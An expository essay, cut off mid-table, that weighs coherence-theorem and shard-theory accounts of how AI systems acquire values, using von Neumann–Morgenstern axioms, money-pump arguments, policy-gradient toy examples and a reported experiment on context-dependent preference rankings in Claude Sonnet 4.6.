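# What language-model behaviour shows about coherence-based and shard-style accounts of AI values

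## Two accounts of AI values and the question of evidence

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study their values mostly by describing two outcomes to a model, asking which it prefers, and repeating the question many times. The answers often form an orderly ranking, but the ranking can change with the context of the question. What these changes imply for more capable AI systems depends on how one expects those systems to acquire their values. According to the coherence account, sufficiently capable, reflective agents come to act approximately as if they were maximising the expected value of one utility function, which is a numerical scale for how good outcomes are. According to the shard account, training forms many values that are shaped by past reinforcement, are tied to particular contexts, and together steer behaviour.

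Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, report a case that seems to bear on both accounts. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs drawn from a list of 50 outcomes. In one outcome, something stops an AI system from replicating and modifying itself. In seven others, someone averts one preventable death this year, each in a different region, such as Europe or South Asia. When the researchers presented the pairs without a writing task, the averted death ranked higher for all seven regions. They then put the same pairs inside a writing task. A line before the options told the model that it was writing a school essay, and a line after them told it to reason within that task before choosing. With this framing, stopping the AI system ranked above the averted death for six of the seven regions. It ranked higher for two regions when the task was a video diary script,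 and for none when it was a news article or a Reddit post.

The rankings come from a statistical fit to all of the model's choices in each setting, not from a count of how often it picked one of these two outcomes over the other. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. For example, a school essay may call for the bigger theme. Still, the ranking of the same options reversed between settings.

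Someone who holds the shard account can say that the flip shows context-bound values, because the essay task activates one set of learned influences and the bare question activates another. This explanation is perhaps too easy, since the same person could have explained a flip in the opposite direction the same way. Someone who holds the coherence account might count the flip as evidence against it. They might also reply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not the kind of agent they meant, or deny that it was inconsistent, because choosing an answer for a pupil's essay is different from choosing what should happen in the world.

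### Where the accounts come from

The coherence account draws on a mathematical result from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think that advanced AI would meet these conditions. He argued that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour.

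His reason was that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, for example by accepting a series of trades that leads back to where it began (a money pump). *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, adds the step that makes this argument specific to AI. Economic competition and natural selection create pressure to remove only the irrationalities that others are currently exploiting, whereas a system that inspects its own structure has reason to remove every weakness it can find, as long as the repair doesn't take too many resources.

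Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the same line of thought in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that if an agent never defeats its own purposes, an observer can describe its behaviour with consistent utilities, but that this doesn't show whether the agent represents utilities as numbers internally or which things it values. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve.

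The shard account started instead with learning. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) asked how human values form and what that implies for AI. Quintin Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary of the central essay, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement builds up. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so the person seeks company again when the friend is near. A later overview, also called *Shard Theory*, extends the claim to AI models trained by reinforcement.

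The disagreement is partly about method. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope gave little weight to the older thesis that a smart system could have nearly any goal, because people had arrived at it by introspection and within frameworks that did not predict deep learning. He wanted to reason about AI goals from what training does.

For some years neither side had much data on AI systems. Then, in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Trhlik and colleagues wrote partly in reply.

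### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers give it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including news reports, forum quarrels and school essays. People with very different values wrote the training text, which is one reason Trhlik and colleagues doubt that a model should have a single outlook.

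Fine-tuning is more training on a much smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the algorithm makes the computations behind high-scoring answers more likely to recur. Neither training on prediction nor training on reward directly gives the model a goal. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, saying that training it to reduce its prediction error does not by itself make reducing that error its goal.

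In the same interview he described language models as mostly the product of prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top". Developers have since put much more into the reinforcement stage. The proportions matter for the shard account because it holds that values come from reinforcement. If Claude's essay flip comes from predicting millions of essays, it fits the account's picture of context-bound values but gives less support to its explanation of where those values come from.

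### Preferences, utility functions and forced choices

Decision theorists write $x \succ y$ when an agent prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$. For a language model, this can simply mean that it picks $x$ over $y$ more often than not. This definition doesn't require settling whether anything inside the model amounts to wanting.

A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each outcome so that $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ (written $x \succ y$). For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the agent's preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it prefers $x$ to $z$). If the agent chooses only between outcomes it is sure to get, any numbers in the right order will do.

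Gambles demand more of the numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In an example from Arbital, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and somebody offers to trade your apple for a coin toss that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The toss is worth

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (3 \times 0.5) = 1.75,$$

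so you should give up the apple. Now let the orange be worth 1.1 and the plum 0.1. You still like oranges best and plums least, but the toss is worth only 0.7 and you should keep the apple. The coherence account is a claim about choices of this sort too, and a tidy ranking of certain outcomes is only part of what it predicts.

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a forced-choice test. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two descriptions and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer A or B. They repeat the question because a language model's answers are partly random, and they swap the order of the options because some models favour whichever comes first. They take the share of answers that favour one option, $x$, as the strength of the model's preference for it.

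The number of questions grows quickly with the number of scenarios. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same method on 144 scenarios and put all 10,296 possible pairs to a model ten times each, for a total of 102,960 queries.

The next step is to see whether one set of utilities can account for the answers. Researchers generally use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one first measures how far apart the two means lie, in units of the combined spread:

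$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0 and both spreads are 1, the formula gives about 0.76. A single utility function plus noise would therefore produce about three answers for $x$ to every one for $y$, so that split is not a sign of incoherence.

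Suppose instead that a model's choices form a cycle, in which it picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each nine times in ten. The formula gives a probability above one half only when the first option has the higher mean. The mean for $x$ would therefore have to be higher than the mean for $y$, $y$'s higher than $z$'s, and $z$'s higher than $x$'s, which is impossible. If the pattern persists over more trials, it is an inconsistency in the strict sense, because no single utility function over the stated outcomes can reproduce it except through random noise.

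The essay flip involves no cycle. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting, and the choices within a setting can be quite orderly even when the order differs between settings. This is context-dependence, a systematic change in choices when the surroundings of the question change but the options do not. If the outcomes are treated as the same in every setting, such a reversal is also an inconsistency, because no single ranking fits both settings. If the surroundings count as part of the outcome, a single utility function can fit, but it would be much less useful for predicting what the model does in untested settings.

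### Credence and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move a credence in a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that your neighbours are away on holiday, and then you notice that their car is gone. The car is gone nine times in ten when they are on holiday, and three times in ten when they aren't, because they drive to the shops. The likelihood ratio is $0.9 / 0.3 = 3$. To update, you convert your 20 per cent credence into odds of 1 to 4 and multiply by the ratio. This gives odds of 3 to 4, or a credence of about 43 per cent.

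The same empty drive is almost no evidence about whether the neighbours will retire abroad in twenty years. The car is about equally likely to be gone this morning whether or not they will, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence barely changes.

The shard account leads one to expect the essay flip, but how strongly the flip supports that account also depends on how probable the flip would be if the account were false. A program that had merely learnt to imitate essay writers might well produce it. A single likelihood ratio between the shard and coherence accounts settles how much to believe each one only if exactly one of them is true.

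### Whether the accounts compete

Omohundro's claim was about sufficiently powerful systems that examine and change themselves. In the talk, he allowed that designers may at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, and remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. A bundle of context-bound values would fairly describe such a starting point. Pope and Turner describe how values form during training. One could accept their account and still expect a reflective agent, one that can notice conflicts among its own values and change how it decides, to reconcile its shards later. The two accounts could then both be true, either of different systems or of one system at different times.

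The two accounts do partly address the same question, though, which is where the process ends. In the introduction to the AXRP interview, the question is whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". At the extremes, these answers exclude each other.

The experiments, however, used present models. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, holds that present AIs give almost no relevant data on the coherence account. If he is right, the essay flip is in the same position as the empty drive and the retirement abroad. But Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice tests on present models to argue that coherent values are already emerging, and anyone who accepts their result as support for the coherence account can hardly dismiss a flip found in the same kind of test. How much the flip should count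 against that account depends on how likely it is that a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 is already the kind of agent the account describes.

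## What coherence arguments predict, and about which agents

Which agents the coherence account covers depends on the argument for it, which begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and getting an apple for certain counts as a lottery with one entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

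- Completeness, as before, but for any two lotteries and not only for sure outcomes.
- Transitivity, likewise extended to lotteries.
- Independence: if the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Somebody who prefers apples to plums also prefers a coin toss for an apple or nothing to a coin toss for a plum or nothing.
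- Continuity: if it prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, then a gamble between $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$ when $L$ is likely enough, and worse than $M$ when $N$ is likely enough. An agent that would never give up $M$ for a gamble with any risk of $N$, however small the risk, breaks this axiom.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some function $u$. In the form that the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem,

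$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ in lottery $L$, and $\succeq$ means "likes at least as much as".

The utilities come from the agent's choices. Suppose it likes oranges best and plums least, with apples in between. If we give the orange a utility of 1 and the plum 0, the axioms guarantee a probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between a sure apple and a gamble that pays an orange with probability $p$ and a plum otherwise. That $p$ is the utility of the apple. With the fruit prices from Arbital's example (orange 2, apple 1, plum 0.5), $p$ is one third, because $\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times 0.5 = 1$. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated gamble with its equivalent chance of an orange. Each gamble reduces to a single probability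 of an orange, and the agent takes the gamble with the higher probability. This scale differs from the prices only in its zero and its unit, so both predict the same choices.

Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if those preferences are complete and transitive, which are two of the four conditions on this list. They treat choices between gambles separately.

The theorem applies only to agents that meet its axioms, and it gives an agent no reason to meet them. Predicting that advanced AI will meet them therefore requires a separate argument, usually the money pump argument.

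### A money pump, and one that survives foresight

Arbital's example is about pizza. Somebody prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Give them a slice with mushrooms and offer to replace it with pineapple for a cent. They pay. A second cent takes them from pineapple to onions, and a third from onions back to mushrooms. They now hold the slice they started with and are three cents poorer. (Arbital charges only for the first swap, so there the round trip costs one cent.)

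The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds this version unconvincing because a dealer who knows more than you do can exploit you even if you are rational. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards. At the third offer, it would trade onions for mushrooms. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with mushrooms and three cents poorer, while refusing would leave it with pineapple and only one cent poorer. It prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so it would refuse the second offer. It therefore accepts the first offer, knowing it will end up with pineapple. It isn't exploited, because it has paid one cent for a slice it prefers to the one it had.

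Gustafsson has a different sequence that works against an agent with foresight. In terms of pizza, the dealer first offers to leave for one cent, and the agent keeps its mushrooms. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers a free swap to onions and leaves if the agent accepts. If it refuses again, it can swap to pineapple for free or keep the mushrooms. The agent foresees that it would take pineapple at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between onions and pineapple, and it would take onions. The first offer is therefore a choice between onions and mushrooms less a cent. If the agent prefers mushrooms to onions by more than a cent's worth, it pays, although it could have kept the same slice for free by refusing every offer.

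Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that cyclic preferences are defective even without a dealer to exploit them, because whichever option a person with such preferences chooses, there is another that they prefer. On his view, being open to exploitation is a symptom of this defect. That helps explain why cyclic preferences seem irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting whether AI systems will have them, since a system could keep the defect if it never led to a loss.

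### The argument in steps

The argument from exploitation to utility maximisation uses the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated when some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying three cents to get one's own slice back is dominated by not trading. The argument then runs:

1. An agent whose preferences no expected-utility function fits is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
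2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing that a system acts this way tells us something useful about what it will do.

The first three steps follow the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The philosopher Adam Bales adds the fourth as a premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), because a description of future AI that fitted every possible behaviour would be of little interest, even if correct.

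### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI risk have often said that theorems show that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function but does not involve dominated strategies. Neither does Savage's theorem, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

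The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that they are.

It is easy to prove the weaker claim that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to go from one outcome to a second, from the second to a third, and from the third back to the first, so it ends up where it started with less money. But an agent can lack cycles just because it has very few preferences, so lacking cycles doesn't imply completeness or even transitivity. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro which, he says, left out completeness and so took the absence of cycles for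 transitivity.

Thornley's title is stronger than his argument requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence in some sense, and one can prove results about money pumps from strong enough assumptions. The substantive question is whether an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. The answer matters a great deal because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

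### Incomplete preferences

An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes the two cases by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it holds eleven. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

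The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A-minus) and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It holds A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but an agent that makes both has given up A for A-minus.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. After turning down A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps the album. By its own preferences it is no worse off, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to the album.

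He also argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The policy would cause a problem only if it ruled out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, while the agent also prefers Y to Z. But by transitivity the agent would then prefer X to Z as well, so with foresight it would have kept X.

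Gustafsson rejects escapes of this kind. He appeals to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the second swap, the agent can no longer reach A, so A's earlier availability is irrelevant. If taking A-minus over B would be permissible in a fresh choice, it is permissible here too. A chain of permissible choices then leads to a needless loss, and Gustafsson blames the gap in the agent's preferences.

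Thornley answers that this argument is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence account is a prediction. To support that prediction, one would have to show that advanced AI systems *will* ignore options they can no longer reach. A system might well consider those options, because doing so protects it from money pumps.

For predicting how AI systems will behave, Thornley's argument seems stronger. Whether the policy is rational by Gustafsson's standard matters little if AI systems can have it and do well with it. But the policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and it makes the agent act increasingly as if its preferences were complete. After passing up A, the agent acts as if it preferred the album to A-minus, and each further refusal settles more comparisons. How much such an agent differs from an expected-utility maximiser would depend on how many gaps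 there are in its preferences and how many options it has refused. The difference could be large if there are many gaps and few refusals.

Gaps also affect how to read a forced-choice test, which doesn't allow the answer "neither". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational agent can look only boundedly rational when it has to state a preference between things it cannot compare. Suppose such an agent chooses A over A-minus 98 times in 100 but cannot compare B with either, so it picks at random and chooses B half the time against each. In the Thurstone model with all spreads equal to 1, the means of A and A-minus are then about 2.9 apart. Even if B's mean is exactly halfway between them, the model predicts that A beats B about 85 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50. A much larger spread for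 B would improve the fit, but it would also move the model's predictions for B against most other outcomes towards 50 per cent. A researcher could record this mismatch as an inconsistency in the agent, even though nobody can money-pump it.

### What exploitation costs, and what avoiding it costs

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model what AI will do, though he argues this only briefly. He instead challenges the first premise as it applies to continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and would not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A rather than B. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. These payments aren't a guaranteed loss, though they may look foolish, because the agent gets something it wants each time. Gustafsson likewise offers only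 what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity.

A defender of the coherence account could accept this, since mathematicians have models of agents whose preferences lack continuity, or even completeness. The defender could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales thinks worth taking seriously. But Bales also rejects the more important premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

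The case for it is that developers work hard to make systems competent, that the market drops less competent ones, and that AI will increasingly help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove exploitability. Bales accepts that they push in that direction but doubts that they remove it completely. Company boards are under heavy competitive pressure and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board made up of these three prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's own preferences may be consistent.

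Removing a cycle from an agent's preferences benefits the agent less than it seems to. The agent loses money to a money pump only if somebody knows its preferences, has the things to trade, and operates the pump. Fraudsters who give false information and investors who know the market better than others can also profit at the expense of agents that satisfy the axioms.

Removing the cycle takes effort that developers could have used to make the system better at finance, which might protect it more. It also takes computing power, as Yudkowsky concedes. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, though he also thinks that competition may over time select for agents that are well described as maximising something.

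The last drawback Bales describes bears on Omohundro's claim that systems able to inspect themselves will repair their irrationalities. If an AI with the pizza cycle wants to build a successor with transitive preferences, it has to give the successor the reverse of one of its own preferences. For example, the AI might prefer mushrooms to onions but build a successor that prefers onions to mushrooms. The successor will then pay to replace mushrooms with onions, which its builder considers a change for the worse. Self-repair may still be worth it, but the builder loses something it cares about.

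Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, namely that optimisation will push AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is still a claim about AI behaviour, and I know of no step in his analysis that rules it out.

### Incoherence as a source of pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already put the argument in terms of pressure. Incoherence is wasteful, so an agent or its makers may have a reason to reduce it, and a selection process may favour agents that waste less. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones. For the agent to be reformed, it or its creator must be able to notice the incoherence, care about it, and be able to make changes.

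Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. She observes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of a million, with nothing otherwise. The two pairs differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, this shared part should not affect which option people choose. People who have had this explained to them can see the conflict and often stick to both choices anyway.

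Some preferences that look incoherent give an agent no reason to change them. In another of Grace's examples, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If it really cares which day it is, these preferences are coherent. But the owner of an AI with such preferences may have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay thirteen dollars for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money.

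The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6's essay flip. If the task matters to the model in the way the day matters to the creature, nothing pushes the model towards a single ranking. Its developer might still want one if the difference harmed customers. Context-dependence by itself is therefore weaker evidence about whether coherence pressures apply than a cycle within a single context would be.

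### Behaviour that fits any utility function

The premise that utility maximisation is informative has its own problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that every behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a creature that only twitches on the ground. Let $h$ be a complete history of the world, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the creature does in } h \text{ exactly what it is disposed to do,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

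The creature maximises $U$ with every twitch. A utility function can also fit the pizza buyer's choices, since they may have wanted exactly that round trip for three cents. If so, saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour, and it doesn't imply that an AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense or gather resources for them. Richard Ngo (2019) examined the disagreement in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it.

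Grace accepts that some utility function makes twitching optimal, but she argues that an agent that starts out caring about money or clicks is very unlikely to end up with that one as it becomes more consistent. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it makes its preferences consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. An agent with consistent prices also wastes less, so it tends to achieve more of what it was already pursuing.

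Her other reply is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She describes an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at five dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at seven dollars a week, and then accepts a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays six dollars for less than it first had for five. The program might just enjoy agreeing to things, but if it chooses based on preferences for good memberships and for money, which it weighs differently in each comparison, then it is losing money by its own standards, even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its choices.

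This reply works only for systems that have something like preferences inside, apart from the behaviour itself. Grace acknowledges that if a creature has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, it isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply to it. So the reply depends mostly on facts about particular systems. Bales reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. To predict anything, one has to limit which utility functions an AI might plausibly have, and that takes knowledge of how developers build it, or perhaps a general reason to expect simple utility functions. The axioms don't provide this knowledge, but a theory of what training does to values might, and the shard account tries to be such a theory.

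### The conditions, and a present language model

The surviving claim depends on four conditions. The agent must be able to work out where its choices conflict and what it loses as a result. It must lose something it cares about. It must be able to reflect, so that it notices the conflict as its own. And it must be able to make lasting changes to how it decides. A developer who notices the conflict and changes how the agent decides can substitute for the last two conditions.

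One can put the trade-off between stakes and costs in a line. There is a reason to repair an inconsistency when

$$q \times s > c,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the inconsistency will ever cause a loss, $s$ is the size of that loss, and $c$ is the cost of finding and removing it. If there is a one in ten chance that a dealer will take an agent round the pizza cycle a hundred times, the expected loss is 30 cents, and a repair that costs a dollar isn't worthwhile. If the same cycle among securities would lose a trading program 50,000 dollars, with the same chance of its happening, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars and the repair is cheap.

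When a language model in a forced-choice test says it prefers one outcome to another, its answer doesn't bring about either outcome. The model also loses nothing by contradicting an earlier answer, so $s$ is zero as far as the test goes. If each question comes in a new conversation, the model cannot see its earlier answers and so cannot notice a conflict. If it did notice one, it could adjust its next answer, but ordinary use doesn't change its weights, so the adjustment would disappear with the conversation unless the system kept notes or a developer trained on the result.

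So the coherence argument does not imply any particular level of consistency for such a model. Someone who accepts every surviving part of it could expect Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be fairly consistent or fairly inconsistent, depending on what its training produced.

It does imply some pressure to change, because developers already have reasons to remove inconsistencies that cost their customers money, whether or not the model reflects on them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which language models got much better at applying Bayes' rule after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model, although this concerns beliefs, not preferences. An earlier version of *Revealed Rationality* cites tests in which models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but less so when they used additional reasoning. These findings suggest that consistency can improve with training and thinking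 time, but neither shows that models are moving towards a single utility function.

If the pressure toward coherence is real, inconsistencies should shrink first where they cause large losses and are easy to find, such as in an agent's purchases, and last in hypothetical questions about averted deaths and self-replicating AI. They should also shrink faster in systems that remember their choices and can change how they choose. Other forces could hide this effect, and the argument doesn't imply how fast inconsistencies should shrink. The strongest evidence against the coherence account would be a system that keeps its inconsistencies even though it can find them, loses by them, and has an easy and lasting way to remove them.

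## What shard theory predicts, and about which training

Pope and Turner's account of how training shapes values starts from the rewards a system has received and what it was doing when it received them. Their standard example is a baby who learns to want juice.

### How a shard forms

At first, the baby has no attitude towards juice. It sees a pouch, grabs it more or less by accident, and gets some juice in its mouth. Innate circuits in the brain respond to the taste of sugar with a reward, which strengthens the computations that were running just before, such as those that recognised the pouch and moved the arm. AI researchers call finding the computations responsible for a reward credit assignment. When the baby next sees a pouch, these computations are more likely to run. After enough repetitions, the sight of a pouch regularly steers the baby towards drinking, and Pope and Turner call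 this influence a juice shard.

A toy version of the learning rule shows why the influence depends on context. Suppose the baby either reaches for the thing in front of it or doesn't, and reaches with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $z$ is −2 plus a weight for each relevant feature of the scene, with one weight for a pouch and another for the kitchen. Both weights start at 0, so $p$ is about 0.12 whatever the scene. One day the baby reaches for a pouch in the kitchen and gets a reward $r = 1$. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm (a standard method of reinforcement learning), with a learning rate of 1, the weight of each feature that was present rises by

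$$r(1 - p) \approx 0.88.$$

The baby now reaches for a pouch in the kitchen with probability 0.44. It reaches for a pouch in the living room with probability 0.25, and still reaches for a dog in the garden with probability 0.12.

The reward $r$ appears in the rule that changes the weights but not in the formula for $p$. The baby reaches in response to the pouch and the kitchen, without estimating how much reward it will get. On AXRP, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes a system's values, not the values themselves. Beren (2022) was puzzled that an agent would not try to maximise the reward used to train it, and resolved this by thinking of shards as cached behaviours. On this view, policy-gradient training gives the agent ready responses, so it doesn't have to work out each time which action would bring the most reward.

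Pope and Turner expect shards to do more than trigger reflexes. While the baby learns to want juice, it also learns to predict its surroundings, and so it acquires a model of the world that includes juice. They expect the shard to make the baby care mostly about the juice in this model, rather than about the taste of sugar or the reward signal. They also expect the shard to influence planning. If remembering juice has led to plans that got the baby juice, the shard will tend to bring up such memories when they are useful. The account gives no reason to expect the baby to use a trick for getting juice that it has never tried, because nothing has reinforced that trick.

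Thoughts can also activate shards. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, mentioned people who don't want Oreos nearby because they would then want to eat them. Pope replied that if these people had fixed utilities for eating Oreos and for being fit, hiding the Oreos would be pointless, because they would make the same choice with the packet in view. On the shard account, planning next month activates different shards from looking at an Oreo, and the shards active during planning can lead someone to hide the packet so that the others are activated less often. A fixed-utility account could also explain the hiding by counting the effort of resisting temptation as part of the outcome, but the shard account explains why resisting takes effort only when the packet is in view.

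### Which assumptions hold for a language model

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain: that most of the cortex starts out roughly random, so people have to learn most of what they value; that it learns by predicting its own inputs; and that innate reward circuits reinforce some of what it does. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that many human values are highly heritable, which he thinks contradicts the account. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the account with research on human learning and finds that the emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the account leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local.

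The account could be wrong about babies and still be right about AI, because developers do start a language model from random numbers, and pre-training is learning by prediction. Pope thinks the similarity between brains and language models goes further. On AXRP, he cited studies in which a linear formula predicts recorded activity in the brain's language areas from a language model's internal activity, and does so much better if the model has been trained. This is some evidence that brains and models come to represent language in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that they come to value things in similar ways.

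The comparison between a baby and a language model is weakest on reward. A baby learns to predict and collects rewards at the same time, and the rewards follow its own actions. A language model can already write in character as many different people before it receives any reward. Reinforcement starts from this state rather than a random one, so a model could have many context-bound influences on its choices that past reinforcement did not create. The overview *Shard Theory* extends the programme only "to a lesser extent" to machine learning beyond agents trained by reinforcement.

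Pope might not accept such a sharp division. In the interview, he described reinforcement of a language model as a way of sampling from the predictor under a condition, and said that a good enough prompt should do much the same. He cited work at Anthropic in which researchers used a reward model (a program that scores text) to label pre-training text, then steered the finished model by putting the label for good text before its answers. On this view, reward training often selects among patterns that the model already learnt from text. That seems a plausible description of the chatbots of 2023, but it weakens the shard account's claim that reinforcement forms values.

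### Chan's nine theses, by subject

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, condensed their account into nine theses in December 2022. The table groups them by subject and keeps his numbering.

| Subject | Thesis | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| How values form in training | 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the trained agent pursues. | Known rewards, then new situations in which the reward and its usual companions come apart |
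| | 6. Final values depend heavily on the path of training and relatively little on the network's architecture. | Many training runs that vary one thing at a time |
| | 7. Developers can reliably shape final values through the schedule of rewards. | Predictions made before training |
| | 8. Agents that learn a goal other than the intended one ("goal misgeneralisation") are not a problem for AI alignment. | Success with thesis 7, on which it depends |
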